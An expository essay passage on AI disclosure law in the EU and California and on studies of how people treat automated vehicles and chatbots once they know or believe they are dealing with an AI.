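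Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act doesn't require providers to inform people that they are dealing with an AI when this is obvious. The Commission wants to limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". It covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers, but not a help-desk chatbot whose replies customers may mistake for a human's. Article 50(1) also doesn't apply when an employee uses an AI to help write to customers, because the customers are not dealing with the AI directly. Another exception covers AI systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an AI undercover agent.

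The Act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service only for scientific research, so researchers would not need to disclose the AI in the voice study described above, though ethics rules on deceiving participants still apply. The Act also excludes testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company therefore cannot rely on that exclusion to try a new sales bot on its ordinary customers without telling them.

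Much of the US activity is at the state level. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) describes two relevant laws that California already has. The first, passed in 2018, forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and so make a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. A bill to amend that law stalled in committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). The second law requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled.

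A third law, AB 1609, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Focal News, *California's 2027 Law Blitz*, 2026) and applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the final text (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026), these businesses may not present a customer service chatbot as human, and they must disclose that it is a chatbot if a reasonable person is likely to mistake it for a human. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, and the penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The exemptions include certain hospital communications and credit reporting agencies, but not research. A large company that tested an undisclosed, convincingly human service bot on Californian customers would therefore probably break the law, even if its only aim was research.

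European rules require providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI unless that is obvious, while Californian rules require businesses to do so only if customers are likely to be misled. If a bot sounds somewhat artificial, customers in Europe should get a notice and customers in California may not. A trial in one place may therefore be a poor guide to results in the other, even with identical software.

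Other states have focused on companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states with laws on them. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Disclosure is a common theme, but the laws differ considerably in which products they cover and what they require.

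### Whether people always have a right to know

The case against requiring bots to identify themselves in every situation draws on the repeated game that Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues studied, in which people cooperated less with a bot once they knew what it was. Talal Rahwan, who led the research, declined to take a moral position, but he said in *Human bias burdens bots* (el-Showk, 2019) that a single policy for every situation may not be best for all objectives. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions* suggests that help desks run by bots might assist people faster if the bots could pass as human. It reports the researchers' view that society will have to decide where transparency matters more than efficiency.

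Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, told el-Showk that people should by default have a right to know they are dealing with an AI in most situations, and at the very least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He added that dealing with another person can have benefits that are hard to measure and that developers trying to save money can easily overlook.

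The two sides give different weight to consequences. If disclosure matters only because of its results, lost cooperation is a direct argument against it. But if people are entitled to decide whether to deal with an AI, a better outcome does not justify hiding the bot from someone who would have refused. The European Commission gives both kinds of reason. It hopes disclosure will stop people from relying too much on AI, and it appeals to autonomy and human dignity.

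The help-desk example is doubtful even when judged by its results. In the game, the bot's skill was in persuading players to resist the temptation to betray their partner. Customers with a wrong bill have no such temptation, so it isn't clear that telling them about the bot would slow anything down. In sales, if a bot sells more when customers don't know it is a bot, the seller clearly gains from hiding it, but the customer may not.

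Many people also say they would act on knowing that they are dealing with an AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites a survey in which 81 per cent of 594 consumers said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. This was a company's own survey of hypothetical choices, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But a customer who prefers a person cannot act on that preference without knowing that a bot has answered.

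Rahwan and Mittelstadt are closer than they may seem, since neither defends an extreme rule. The EU does not recognise an absolute right to know about the AI either, given its exception for criminal investigations. Rahwan and Mittelstadt disagree over who has to make the case for hiding or disclosing the AI in a particular situation. It seems better to put that burden on whoever wants to hide it, because they usually gain from hiding it and are the only ones who know it is there.

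### Four hard cases

If a service bot must identify itself, its trial should tell customers that it is a bot and give them the options they will have in practice. Under AB 1609, customers can ask for a person, and the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. Some customers will ask for a person as soon as they learn that they are talking to a bot. A trial that keeps every participant in the conversation would then measure how well the bot serves people who, in practice, would have left. The company should count how many leave and report results both for everyone who contacted it and for those who stayed.

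A fraudster's bot that poses as a person is the opposite case. The fraudster will ignore disclosure laws, so a trial in which participants know about the bot would underestimate the danger. The average over all targets can also be misleading, because calls cost the fraudster very little. Suppose a bot makes 100,000 calls, 95 per cent of people recognise it and hang up, and a tenth of the rest send money. The bot then has 500 victims, even though they are only 0.5 per cent of the people called. Researchers therefore need to know how many people the bot would fool and to estimate Y(AI, human) among them, since they may be more trusting than the average participant. Stealing participants' money would be unethical, so researchers have to measure something milder, such as whether participants agree to a harmless request.

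In a trial of a companion chatbot, it is not enough for participants to share real users' belief that they are talking to an AI. Someone who has talked to a companion every evening for a year may know that it is an AI and still confide in it and miss it as they would a friend. A researcher can give a new participant the same belief by showing a label, but cannot create the relationship in an hour, so the trial would match the target setting in AI awareness and still miss most of what matters. It makes more sense to study existing users over weeks or months. Researchers could randomly vary when users are reminded that the chatbot is an AI, and measure whether this changes how much they disclose or how often they return. This would also test the reminders that the European Commission recommends, which may have little effect on people who already know they are talking to an AI.

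A privately owned AV with no markings may look like any other car. Most people around it will assume that a human is driving, so briefing them beforehand or putting a large company logo on the door would bias the test. But researchers should not disguise the car more than its owner would. If the driver's seat is empty, a pedestrian in front may notice, while a driver behind sees only the boot, so researchers need a separate p for each group. It is unclear whether Article 50 requires such a car to identify itself to people on the street. The article covers physical as well as spoken interaction, and the European Commission's examples include humanoid robots and robotic pets, but not cars. As AVs become more common, people may start to treat any car as a possible AV.

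## Drivers and pedestrians around recognisable automated vehicles

People who recognise an automated vehicle (AV) may treat it differently from other cars, and Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, predicts that they will take advantage of it. Millard-Ball compares crosswalks to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians usually let cars go first, even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose from a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. An AV doesn't get drunk or distracted, and it obeys traffic law, so pedestrians can step out in front of it as long as it has room to brake.

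Millard-Ball expects pedestrians in dense city centres to cross in front of AVs at will and cyclists to ride in the middle of the lane, which would slow AVs down badly. The prediction assumes that people can tell which cars drive themselves. According to The Drive, a motoring website, Millard-Ball accepts that while AVs and ordinary cars share the road, uncertainty may lead people to wait until they are sure a car has seen them.

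### The crossing game

Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, put numbers on this kind of encounter. In one of their games, a cyclist and a car reach a zebra crossing together and each has to decide at once whether to go. If a human is driving the car, these are the cyclist's payoffs:

| | Car keeps going | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
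| Cyclist waits | 8 | 6 |
| Cyclist rides across | −500 | 20 |

The exact figures are arbitrary, but they make a crash far worse than a delay. The table omits a third option, getting off and walking across, because it is never the cyclist's best choice here.

If the driver keeps going with probability q, riding across is worth 20 − 520q on average and waiting is worth 6 + 2q. Riding across is better only if q is below 14/522, or about 2.7 per cent. In one solution of the game, drivers keep going that often and cyclists ride across about 6 per cent of the time. In this model, an AV does best by stopping, whatever the cyclist does, so a cyclist who recognises one always rides across.

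Cyclists who can't tell the cars apart have to decide whether to cross based on how common AVs are. Suppose AVs always stop but one human driver in ten does not. With Michieli and Badia's payoffs, which also make waiting worth slightly less in front of an AV than in front of a human driver, riding across is then worthwhile only if more than 69 per cent of cars are AVs. Recognisability therefore matters most while AVs are still rare, because cyclists can take advantage of the first clearly marked AV they meet.

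In Michieli and Badia's simulations, collisions became less frequent as the share of AVs rose, even though cyclists became bolder. This result depends on the assumption that AVs always stop, and a real AV cannot stop in time for a cyclist who rides out too late. When Michieli and Badia changed the law in the model, removing the cyclist's priority and adding a fine, the cyclist was better off waiting even if the AV would have stopped.

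Engineers could also build an AV that does not always yield. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested one whose software followed a model called Sequential Chicken. In this model, the car and the pedestrian repeatedly choose between slow and fast as they approach each other, and the car always has at least a small chance of not giving way. Each of 27 volunteers made 20 crossings in front of it. They were told in writing that the vehicle used AI and might try to pass first, and that a safety passenger would abort the crossing if they were at risk.

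The model fitted the volunteers' behaviour best when it treated a collision as no worse than a three-second delay. The figure may be this low because the car moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and the volunteers knew that someone could stop it. Soni and Fox also suggest that the three seconds may partly reflect the discomfort of a near miss.

The safety passenger had to make three emergency stops. The participants involved later said that they had deliberately tested the passenger and would have been less aggressive without one. They were taking advantage of the study's safety arrangements rather than a cautious AI. Treating such behaviour as a reaction to automated vehicles in general would mistake the effect of knowing they were in a study for the effect of knowing they were dealing with an AI.

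### "Self-driving" signs on a Maryland highway

Drivers who pass a research car on a public road don't know that they are in a study. *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In 2019, researchers drove a Cadillac around a loop of Maryland highways and observed the surrounding traffic. The car looked ordinary on some trips, while on others it had "self-driving" and "automated vehicle" written on its sides and rear, a pod on the roof and an illuminated sign that read either "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF".

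The same person sat at the wheel on every trip. On half the trips, the driver steered by hand, kept up with traffic at up to 5 mph over the speed limit and let the speed vary a little. On the other half, the driver used Super Cruise, a system that steers and controls speed while a human supervises, and kept both hands out of sight. On these trips the car held its lane precisely and never exceeded the limit. The three appearances and two driving styles gave six conditions with eight trips each, for a total of 48 trips.

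The signs attracted attention. When the car had no signs, 35 of the 1,200 passing drivers an observer watched (3%) looked at it for more than two seconds. When it had signs, 758 of 2,558 (30%) did. Drivers also took longer to pass the car when it had signs, averaging 5.5 to 6.0 seconds rather than 4.4 to 4.6. People in 28 vehicles appeared to photograph or film the car, always when it had signs.

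The table combines both driving styles. The percentages are of passing drivers in the first three rows, of vehicles following the car in the fourth, and of vehicles moving into its lane in the last.

| What other drivers did | No signs | "Automation OFF" | "Automation ON" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at the car for over 2 seconds | 2.9 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| Looked surprised | 0.1 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| Moved to a lane further away | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
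| Tailgated (under 1 second behind for at least 20 seconds) | 11.1 | 14.1 | 10.2 |
| Cut in (under 0.6 seconds ahead) | 11.8 | 12.7 | 14.3 |

Jenness and colleagues found no significant difference in tailgating or cut-ins between the signed and unsigned cars. Drivers were more likely to move away from the signed car, the opposite of what Millard-Ball's argument would suggest. The long glances may be a bigger safety problem than bullying, because earlier research links looking away from the road for that long to a higher crash risk.

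The cut-in result does not rule out a modest effect of the signs. With signs, 13.5 per cent of vehicles that entered the car's lane cut in closely, compared with 11.8 per cent without. If each vehicle is treated as independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 2 percentage points fewer close cut-ins with signs to 5 points more. The study had a good chance of detecting a rise from 12 to 18 per cent, but not one from 12 to 14. Drivers also had little to gain from exploiting this car, because it usually kept to the right-hand lane outside rush hour and most people in a hurry could pass it on the left.

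### What "ON" and "OFF" add

Drivers may have reacted to the signed car because it looked odd. Nobody was testing AVs in the Maryland area at the time, and a car with a roof pod and large lettering would probably attract attention whatever the lettering said. Comparing the two illuminated signs helps test this explanation, because the car looked almost equally strange with either of them. If drivers reacted only to its strangeness, "ON" and "OFF" should have had the same effect.

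There was no significant difference between the two signs on most measures (passing times, lane changes, long glances, gestures, photographs and cut-ins). However, drivers were more likely to look surprised at the "ON" sign and less likely to tailgate the vehicle displaying it. Jenness and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the signs mattered as well as their novelty.

Neither difference is strong evidence. The observer who judged whether drivers looked surprised knew which sign was lit. The researchers had planned for people who did not know which sign was lit to code the faces from video, but the picture quality was too poor. Radar measured the tailgating, so the observer's expectations could not affect that measurement. However, the tailgating result (p = 0.022) was one of about eight comparisons between the signs and would not be statistically significant after a strict correction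 for multiple comparisons.

The tailgating figures are also hard to interpret as a reaction to automation. Drivers tailgated the "ON" car almost as often as the car without signs (10.2 and 11.1 per cent), and the difference should have been clearer if believing that the AI was driving made people keep their distance. Most of the gap between the two signs comes from the higher rate for "OFF". Drivers may have been less patient with a human in a self-driving car, or the higher rate may have been chance.

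A better test of novelty would mark the car with equally strange lettering about something unrelated to automation, and Jenness and colleagues suggest further research along these lines. It would also help to change the car's appearance from trip to trip. In this study the researchers could apply the lettering only once, so all the signed trips came in a single block between two blocks of unsigned ones.

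### Cutting in front of a Waymo car

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes recordings its cars make of their own movements and the traffic around them. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched almost 26,000 of these recordings, each about nine seconds long, for human drivers changing lanes in front of another vehicle. They found 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of other human drivers. The median gap to the vehicle behind was 7.58 metres when that vehicle was the Waymo car and 9.57 metres when it was human-driven.

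Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers exploit the AV because they know it will give way. Others may have learned that it brakes reliably, and so feel safe leaving it less room. Both explanations require drivers to recognise the AV, or at least to notice how it drives.

Gaps under 5 metres were less common in front of the AV than in front of human drivers (9.1 versus 14.4 per cent). Gaps between 5 and 10 metres were far more common (58.9 versus 37.4 per cent), and gaps above 10 metres were less common. This is possibly because the Waymo cars drive much like one another, while human drivers' habits vary. Uniform driving could produce more uniform gaps even if nobody recognised the car.

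This comparison measures the sum of the source effect and the label effect, because both the driver behind and what the person cutting in can see are different. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that part of the result may arise because the AV leaves more space ahead of itself. Someone changing lanes needs room for their own car and a margin at each end, so many people will not try to cut in front of a human driver who follows closely. The recordings show the gaps that drivers accepted, not those they rejected, so a difference in accepted gaps may reflect a difference in the gaps available.

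The roads also differed. Cars that cut in front of the AV were travelling at a median of 51.7 km/h, compared with 37.7 km/h for the other cut-ins, which covered more slow urban driving. The difference in distance remained when Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cases where the vehicle behind was moving at 40 to 65 km/h (7.51 versus 9.25 metres). Speed alone is therefore unlikely to explain it, but this comparison does not control for traffic density or following distance.

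If recognition alone determines how drivers behave, the Waymo and Maryland results cannot both be right about AVs in general. Differences in how the studies measured cut-ins probably don't explain the disagreement. At 50 km/h, the NHTSA limit of 0.6 seconds is about 8.3 metres, which lies between the two Waymo medians, so by that measure too drivers would have cut in closely more often in front of the AV. But the Waymo car was recognisable and also had its own way of driving, whereas the Maryland car had a human at the wheel and its driving style did not depend on its signs.

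### Two recognisable AVs with different driving styles

Comparing makes of AV gives some idea of how much driving style matters. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) used data from Waymo and from test cars run by the ride-hailing company Lyft to study junctions where every approach has a stop sign. Both fleets had conspicuous roof sensors, so other drivers could recognise either one.

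The Lyft cars were more cautious than the Waymo cars. When a human driver crossed first, the Lyft car followed 7.35 seconds later on average and the Waymo car 5.33 seconds later. Human drivers followed each other after 4 to 5 seconds. People also seemed to take advantage of the Lyft cars more often. The Lyft car had more often been on course to arrive first in the moments before a human driver went ahead of it.

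This fits the idea that people exploit caution they can see, rather than the fact that a car is automated. But the fleets drove in different places, and Rahmani and colleagues judged the difference between them by looking at graphs. Their statistical test compared encounters in which the AV went first with those in which it went second, separately for each fleet. The difference was significant for Lyft and not for Waymo, but for Waymo crossings it was only moderately smaller (0.13 compared with 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1). Waymo's result may therefore have missed significance largely because its sample was smaller.

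Rahmani and colleagues also mention critics who doubt whether recordings made by AVs can show how people adapt to AVs. The AV is present in every recording and influences the traffic it records.

### One driver with two disguises

In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) at Delft University of Technology kept the driving the same and changed only the car's appearance. (This is a different Soni from the one who worked with Fox.) Eighteen men drove their own cars on a quiet Dutch road and repeatedly met a Toyota Prius. In some encounters it looked ordinary, and in others it had a fake laser sensor on the roof and a "self-driving" sticker on the side to make it look automated. The same professional drove the Prius every time, at the same planned speeds, but held the wheel lower when the car was meant to look automated.

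At the start of each run, the participant waited at the exit of a car park while the Prius approached at 40 km/h. The participant lowered a hand at the last moment when they would still have pulled out in front of it. The critical gap is the time the Prius still needed to reach them at that moment, and a smaller gap means a bolder driver. Critical gaps were significantly smaller when the Prius looked automated.

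Because the driving stayed the same, this is evidence of a label effect, but it may not carry over to ordinary traffic. Lowering a hand carries no risk, unlike pulling out. The researchers had also shown participants pictures of both versions and explained how to tell them apart, so it was fairly obvious what the study was comparing.

People's beliefs about the AV also seem to have affected their behaviour. Before their last three runs with the "AV", participants read either that it drove very safely and predicted others accurately, or that it could not always detect its surroundings. After the favourable message, the average critical gap fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds. After the unfavourable one, the change from 6.72 to 6.54 seconds was not significant. Some of the fall may have come from practice, since the message always came after earlier encounters with the "AV". The two groups, of eight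 or nine people each, also did not differ significantly after the messages.

The warning may have had little effect because participants could see a person in the Prius. They said they felt safe because a driver could take over if something went wrong. They would not have that reassurance around a robotaxi with an empty front seat.

Participants did not follow the "AV" any more closely than the ordinary car. But after overtaking it, those who had read the favourable message pulled back in with a gap of 1.3 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds among participants who had not yet read any message. Soni and colleagues think this is because drivers behind an AV are responsible for their own distance, whereas drivers who pull out in front of it leave the AV to react. If so, tailgating is a poor measure of exploitation, and researchers should concentrate on how drivers behave in front of the AV.

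Simulator studies are less consistent. Soni and colleagues cite a British experiment in which 42 people kept shorter distances when driving beside platoons of automated vehicles. The platoons drove with short gaps, so participants may have copied them without thinking about automation. Soni and colleagues also cite a German experiment in which 17 drivers under time pressure were more willing to pull out in front of an AV. In another simulation, on highways, marking the AV made no measurable difference to how people drove.

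Averages can hide opposite reactions. *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, another simulator study, found that more than 90 per cent of participants changed their behaviour significantly, but in different ways. In a field experiment with ten drivers that Soni and colleagues cite, people who believed in AVs followed them more closely, while sceptics kept further back. If half of all drivers left a gap one second shorter and the other half left one a second longer, the average gap would stay the same, but the drivers who left shorter gaps might cause more crashes.

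### Pedestrians who see no driver

*Ghost Driver*, a Stanford University study by Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, examined how pedestrians reacted to a car that seemed to have no driver. The driver was hidden inside a costume shaped like a car seat, and the car had sensors on the outside and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car". The researchers filmed 67 people who encountered it on campus, 49 at a crosswalk and 18 at a traffic circle. Of 30 people interviewed afterwards, 26 had thought the car was driving itself, and 24 had noticed that it had no visible driver.

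Nearly everyone appeared to cross normally. Only two people clearly walked around the car to avoid passing in front of it. Both did so on a day when the hidden driver approached faster and deliberately started moving again after stopping, which suggests that the car's behaviour worried them more than the empty seat. Several others hesitated or looked for a driver when the car did this.

Most people were also forgiving of the car. One pedestrian, annoyed when it crept forward, said that a human driver would have provoked a much more negative reaction. Knowing that a car is automated may therefore change how people judge it even when it does not change how they cross. A trial that measures only crossing behaviour would miss this effect, and one that relies on questionnaires might exaggerate its importance for safety.

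Rothenbücher and colleagues did not film the same car with a visible driver, so they relied on their own judgement that people behaved normally. Stanford students may also be unusually relaxed about such cars. *Interaction between pedestrians and Wizard of Oz automated vehicles* (Rodríguez Palmeiro, 2017) included an ordinary car for comparison. On a closed road, a passenger drove the supposed AV with a joystick while a fake driver sat behind the wheel, sometimes reading a newspaper. In some conditions the car also carried signs on its roof, or on its bonnet and sides.

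Most participants noticed these features and said the features had influenced them, but neither their critical gaps nor their reported stress differed significantly with the car's appearance. Asking pedestrians whether an AV affects them is evidently a poor substitute for measuring what they do.

The crossing game can explain why pedestrians might recognise an AV and still not take advantage of it. With Michieli and Badia's payoffs, going first in front of an AV is worthwhile only if the chance that it fails to stop is below about 3.3 per cent, so someone who is 95 per cent sure that it will stop should wait. Drivers are better protected in a collision and can act with less certainty, which may be why the Delft drivers became bolder and Rodríguez Palmeiro's pedestrians did not.

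### Whether people can tell, and whether AVs should be marked

In all of these experiments, the researchers made the AV easy to recognise. Soni and colleagues also taught participants what to look for, and they say it is still unclear whether drivers would recognise an AV without that help. Recognising an AV can only change a person's decision if it happens before they decide. Millard-Ball told UC Santa Cruz of wanting to step out in front of an AV but always noticing it a bit too late.

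The Maryland study shows how hard it is to check what drivers in traffic noticed and believed. Fewer than a third of drivers gave the car with the signs a long look. Others may have read the lettering in a quick glance or missed it, and nobody could stop drivers on the highway to ask what they believed. If many missed it, they diluted the measured effect of the signs, as readers who miss an AI label do.

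Jenness and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether making automated vehicles easy to identify would improve safety. A marking could help other drivers expect a car that keeps strictly to the speed limit and stops fully at every stop sign. It could also distract them or encourage them to push in ahead of it. The balance may differ between a highway, where drivers gain little from pushing in, and a crowded city street, where going first can save time at every crossing.

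Manufacturers could reduce exploitation by leaving their AVs unmarked, but people may recognise them anyway from the roof sensors, the empty driver's seat or the way they hesitate at every junction. If so, leaving AVs unmarked would mainly stop other drivers from recognising them at a distance, before those clues are visible.

### Novelty and repeated encounters

Almost all drivers in the Maryland study had probably never encountered an AV before. As AVs become familiar, people are likely to stare at them and photograph them less often. But people could exploit AVs more often once they learn that the cars will yield. A short study in a place without AVs may therefore overestimate distraction and underestimate bullying.

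The Delft experiment gives a small hint of such learning. When participants had to follow the "AV" for a while before overtaking, they pulled back in closer in front of it as the encounters went on, and this trend was fairly strong (correlation −0.51). There was no such trend when they overtook without slowing down first. But each participant met the "AV" only six times, and may just have been getting used to the road and the task.

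The Waymo recordings come from cities such as San Francisco and Phoenix, where AVs were already driving extensively in 2019. Drivers there may have left less room than Maryland's result would suggest because they were used to AVs. But comparing the two places cannot show that this is the cause, since the roads, the cars and the years differ too. Researchers could observe the same junctions from before a robotaxi service starts until a year or two afterwards, with similar junctions elsewhere for comparison. They would also have to record changes to the AV's software, because if the company makes its cars more assertive, people may stop pushing in front of them without having changed their attitude to AVs.

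### An experiment that could reconcile the results

The Maryland and Waymo results would be consistent if drivers pushed in only when they recognised the car as an AV and had learned that it gives way. The signs in Maryland labelled the car as an AV, but drivers there had no experience of such cars. Drivers around Waymo's cars could recognise them by their appearance and had the chance to learn how they behave. The favourable message in Delft may have substituted for experience.

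Researchers could test this with a car that can look either ordinary or automated and can drive either like a typical human or like a cautious AV, leaving as much space ahead as a robotaxi does. They would combine appearance and driving style at random, and run the test in a city that already has robotaxis and in one that does not.

If following distance alone explains the Waymo gaps, the cautious car should attract closer cut-ins even when it looks ordinary. If recognition alone explains them, the car that looks automated should attract closer cut-ins whatever its driving style. If people combine what they see with what they have learned, cut-ins should be closest in front of the car that looks automated, and the difference should be larger in the city with robotaxis.

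Researchers would need about 6,500 vehicles entering the car's lane for each appearance of the car tested to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in close cut-ins as small as the one in Maryland, from 11.8 to 13.5 per cent. The NHTSA study recorded 1,300 in total. Researchers would need fewer if they measured the exact size of every gap instead of counting only those below a limit. Recording the gaps that drivers turn down would also help to separate the effect of bolder drivers from that of cars leaving more room.

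## Talking to a chatbot: sales, support and persuasion

People around an AV react mainly to how it moves, but people talking to a chatbot also write its input. Participants who think they are talking to a machine may judge the same reply differently. They may also write different messages, which lead to different replies. A customer who types "broken, refund" will probably get less useful help than one who explains what went wrong.

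### Shorter and blunter messages

The University of Würzburg describes a study by Moritz Reis, Wilfried Kunde and colleagues in which 500 people wrote reports of imaginary symptoms, such as an unusual headache. Some believed a doctor would read their report, and others believed an AI chatbot would. Reports for a doctor averaged about 255 characters and reports for a chatbot about 228, according to Medical Dialogues' *Incomplete Symptom Reporting to AI May Affect Health Assessments, Study Suggests*. The reports for a chatbot were also less detailed.

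A test can therefore make a system look better than it is. If a hospital tests a symptom checker on messages that patients wrote to doctors, the checker gets somewhat fuller descriptions than patients would give it directly.

Real customers also seem to write differently when they are messaging a chatbot rather than a person. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared customers' messages to human agents with messages to chatbots, using an AI model to score each one from 1 to 5. Messages to people scored 14.5 per cent higher for politeness and 5.3 per cent higher for grammar, but were about equally informative and clear. Customers were not randomly assigned to a person or a chatbot, so those who wrote to a chatbot may have had simpler problems or been in more of a hurry.

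Zhang and Yu also trained a model on 13,000 messages to human agents and tested how well it identified what people wanted when they wrote to a chatbot. Adding blunter and more formal rewrites of the same messages to the training data improved its accuracy by 2.9 per cent. They attribute the gain to the variety of styles, although the expanded set was also about three times as large. The modest gain suggests that bluntness alone does little to reduce accuracy, at least when the model only has to identify what a customer wants.

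People may write this way because they care less about how they come across to a machine. Zhang and Yu cite an earlier study in which customers used more words and more complex sentences once they knew human employees were working alongside a chatbot.

But people keep some of their conversational habits when they talk to a chatbot. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) analysed real ChatGPT conversations and found that users adapted to the chatbot's style about as much as people adapt to each other's.

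### Knowledge, empathy and fear of judgement

A label also changes what people expect from the other party. In the sales calls reported in *Machines vs. Humans*, customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it. They bought less because they thought it knew less and had less empathy.

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* separates the effect of a reply's wording from the effect of who readers think wrote it. Participants rated replies to patients' questions in an online forum, some written by physicians and some by a chatbot. They rated replies as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written them, regardless of who had. Chatbot replies that the researchers had attributed to a physician received the highest ratings. Customers who know they are talking to a support bot may therefore find it less empathetic than a human agent, even if its replies are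 more warmly worded.

People who fear judgement may instead be more open with a machine, as in the experiment with socially anxious people and a virtual character. But *Digital Confessions* compared a chatbot with a human partner in an experiment with 286 people and found no difference in how intimate participants said their disclosures were.

The effect probably depends on how much a person fears being judged. Someone with nothing to hide has little reason to tell a machine more than they would tell a person, and may just make less effort with the machine.

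### Sales calls and offers of freight

The 2019 sales experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because voice bots and people's experience of them have changed a great deal. In its highly structured calls, undisclosed bots were about four times as effective as inexperienced workers. Disclosure cut the bots' sales by about 80 per cent, to slightly less than inexperienced workers would have sold. If the company had run only a disclosed trial, it would have concluded that its bots were no better than inexperienced workers.

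The drop was smaller when the bot identified itself late in the call, and among customers who had used AI before. European disclosure rules largely rule out late disclosure. But far more people have used AI now than in 2019, so the same calls might produce a smaller drop today.

A later field experiment found a much smaller effect. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, had a chatbot phone 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform to offer them loads. In one group, the bot introduced itself as an AI, which lowered the response rate by 11 percentage points, from roughly 85 per cent.

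Some drivers dropped out when they heard that the caller was an AI, but the disclosure did not significantly change how many showed interest in the load. The full results in Xu and colleagues' online appendix show an increase of 0.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval −2.4 to 4.0) across 10,703 calls. The drivers who dropped out were therefore probably people who wouldn't have wanted the load anyway.

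Disclosure may have done less harm here because less was at stake in the conversation. A driver mainly needed to hear where the load was and where it was going, and would discuss the price with a person later. Customers deciding whether to buy something have more reason to care whether the caller understands them. The disclosure was also easy to miss, because it was a single phrase in the greeting and the bot then called itself the dispatcher, just as it did in the undisclosed calls. The technology was not much newer, since the platform had already adopted the improved version of the bot by December 2022.

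In that improved version, Xu and colleagues added words such as "well" and "uh" to the script. Disclosure then lowered the response rate by only about 5.5 points, instead of 11. The added words raised interest in the load by about 13 points without disclosure and 14 points with it. A disclosed trial would have underestimated how many drivers respond to an undisclosed bot, but it would have led to the same choice of script. A company that only wants to choose between two designs may not need to hide the AI.

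### Closeness to a partner who may be an AI

A support service or companion needs people to keep talking and to feel that someone is listening. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues studied how people begin to feel close to a conversation partner in two double-blind trials with 492 students in Germany (*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, 2026). Participants answered a series of questions, reading a partner's answer to each one after giving their own. At the end they rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from least to most overlap.

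The answers came either from students or from fictional characters generated by PaLM 2, a Google language model. The researchers had collected the answers in advance and used random delays to make the exchange seem live. In the first trial, they told all participants that their partner was human. The AI's answers produced more closeness than the students' answers when the questions were personal, such as one about a most treasured memory, but there was no significant difference for small talk.

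The second trial used only the personal questions and added groups who believed their partner was an AI. In these average closeness ratings, the two figures for the AI label are approximate and are derived from the other averages in the article.

| Who wrote the answers | Label: human | Label: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.85 | 3.7 |
| AI | 4.48 | 3.7 |

In a disclosed trial, the AI would have scored 3.7 and the humans 3.85, so the two would have seemed about equally good at creating closeness. The trial would not have shown that a source effect of about +0.6 and a label effect of about −0.7 had nearly cancelled out.

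Kleinert and colleagues conclude that AI outperforms humans only when people think it is human. Their data don't support a claim this strong, because the interaction between source and label was not significant (p = 0.155). The AI label may have lowered closeness by the same amount whether the partner was a human or an AI. The comparison also used only six human and six AI partners, so a few unusually reserved students could have made the AI look better.

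The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. When the AI's answers were labelled as human, closeness rose by 1.33 points during the main exchange, compared with 1.02 when they were labelled as AI. This difference accounts for only about 0.3 of the final 0.7-point gap between the labels. The rest was already there after a few warm-up questions about things like the partner's name and studies, so participants seem to have begun with lower expectations of an AI.

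Participants also wrote less when they believed the partner was an AI (an average of 182 words instead of 198), although what they wrote was no less personal. The partner's replies already existed, so the shorter answers could not affect them. In a live conversation, a chatbot would have less to respond to, so the label could do more harm than it did in this trial.

### An identical chatbot called Sam

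*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues in which 22 people each talked to two chatbots that followed the same script. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. Participants wrote more to Sam and found that conversation more comforting, but they rated D12 as slightly friendlier and used more emotional language with it. A trial of D12 alone would have recorded the shorter answers but not shown that a different introduction could lengthen them.

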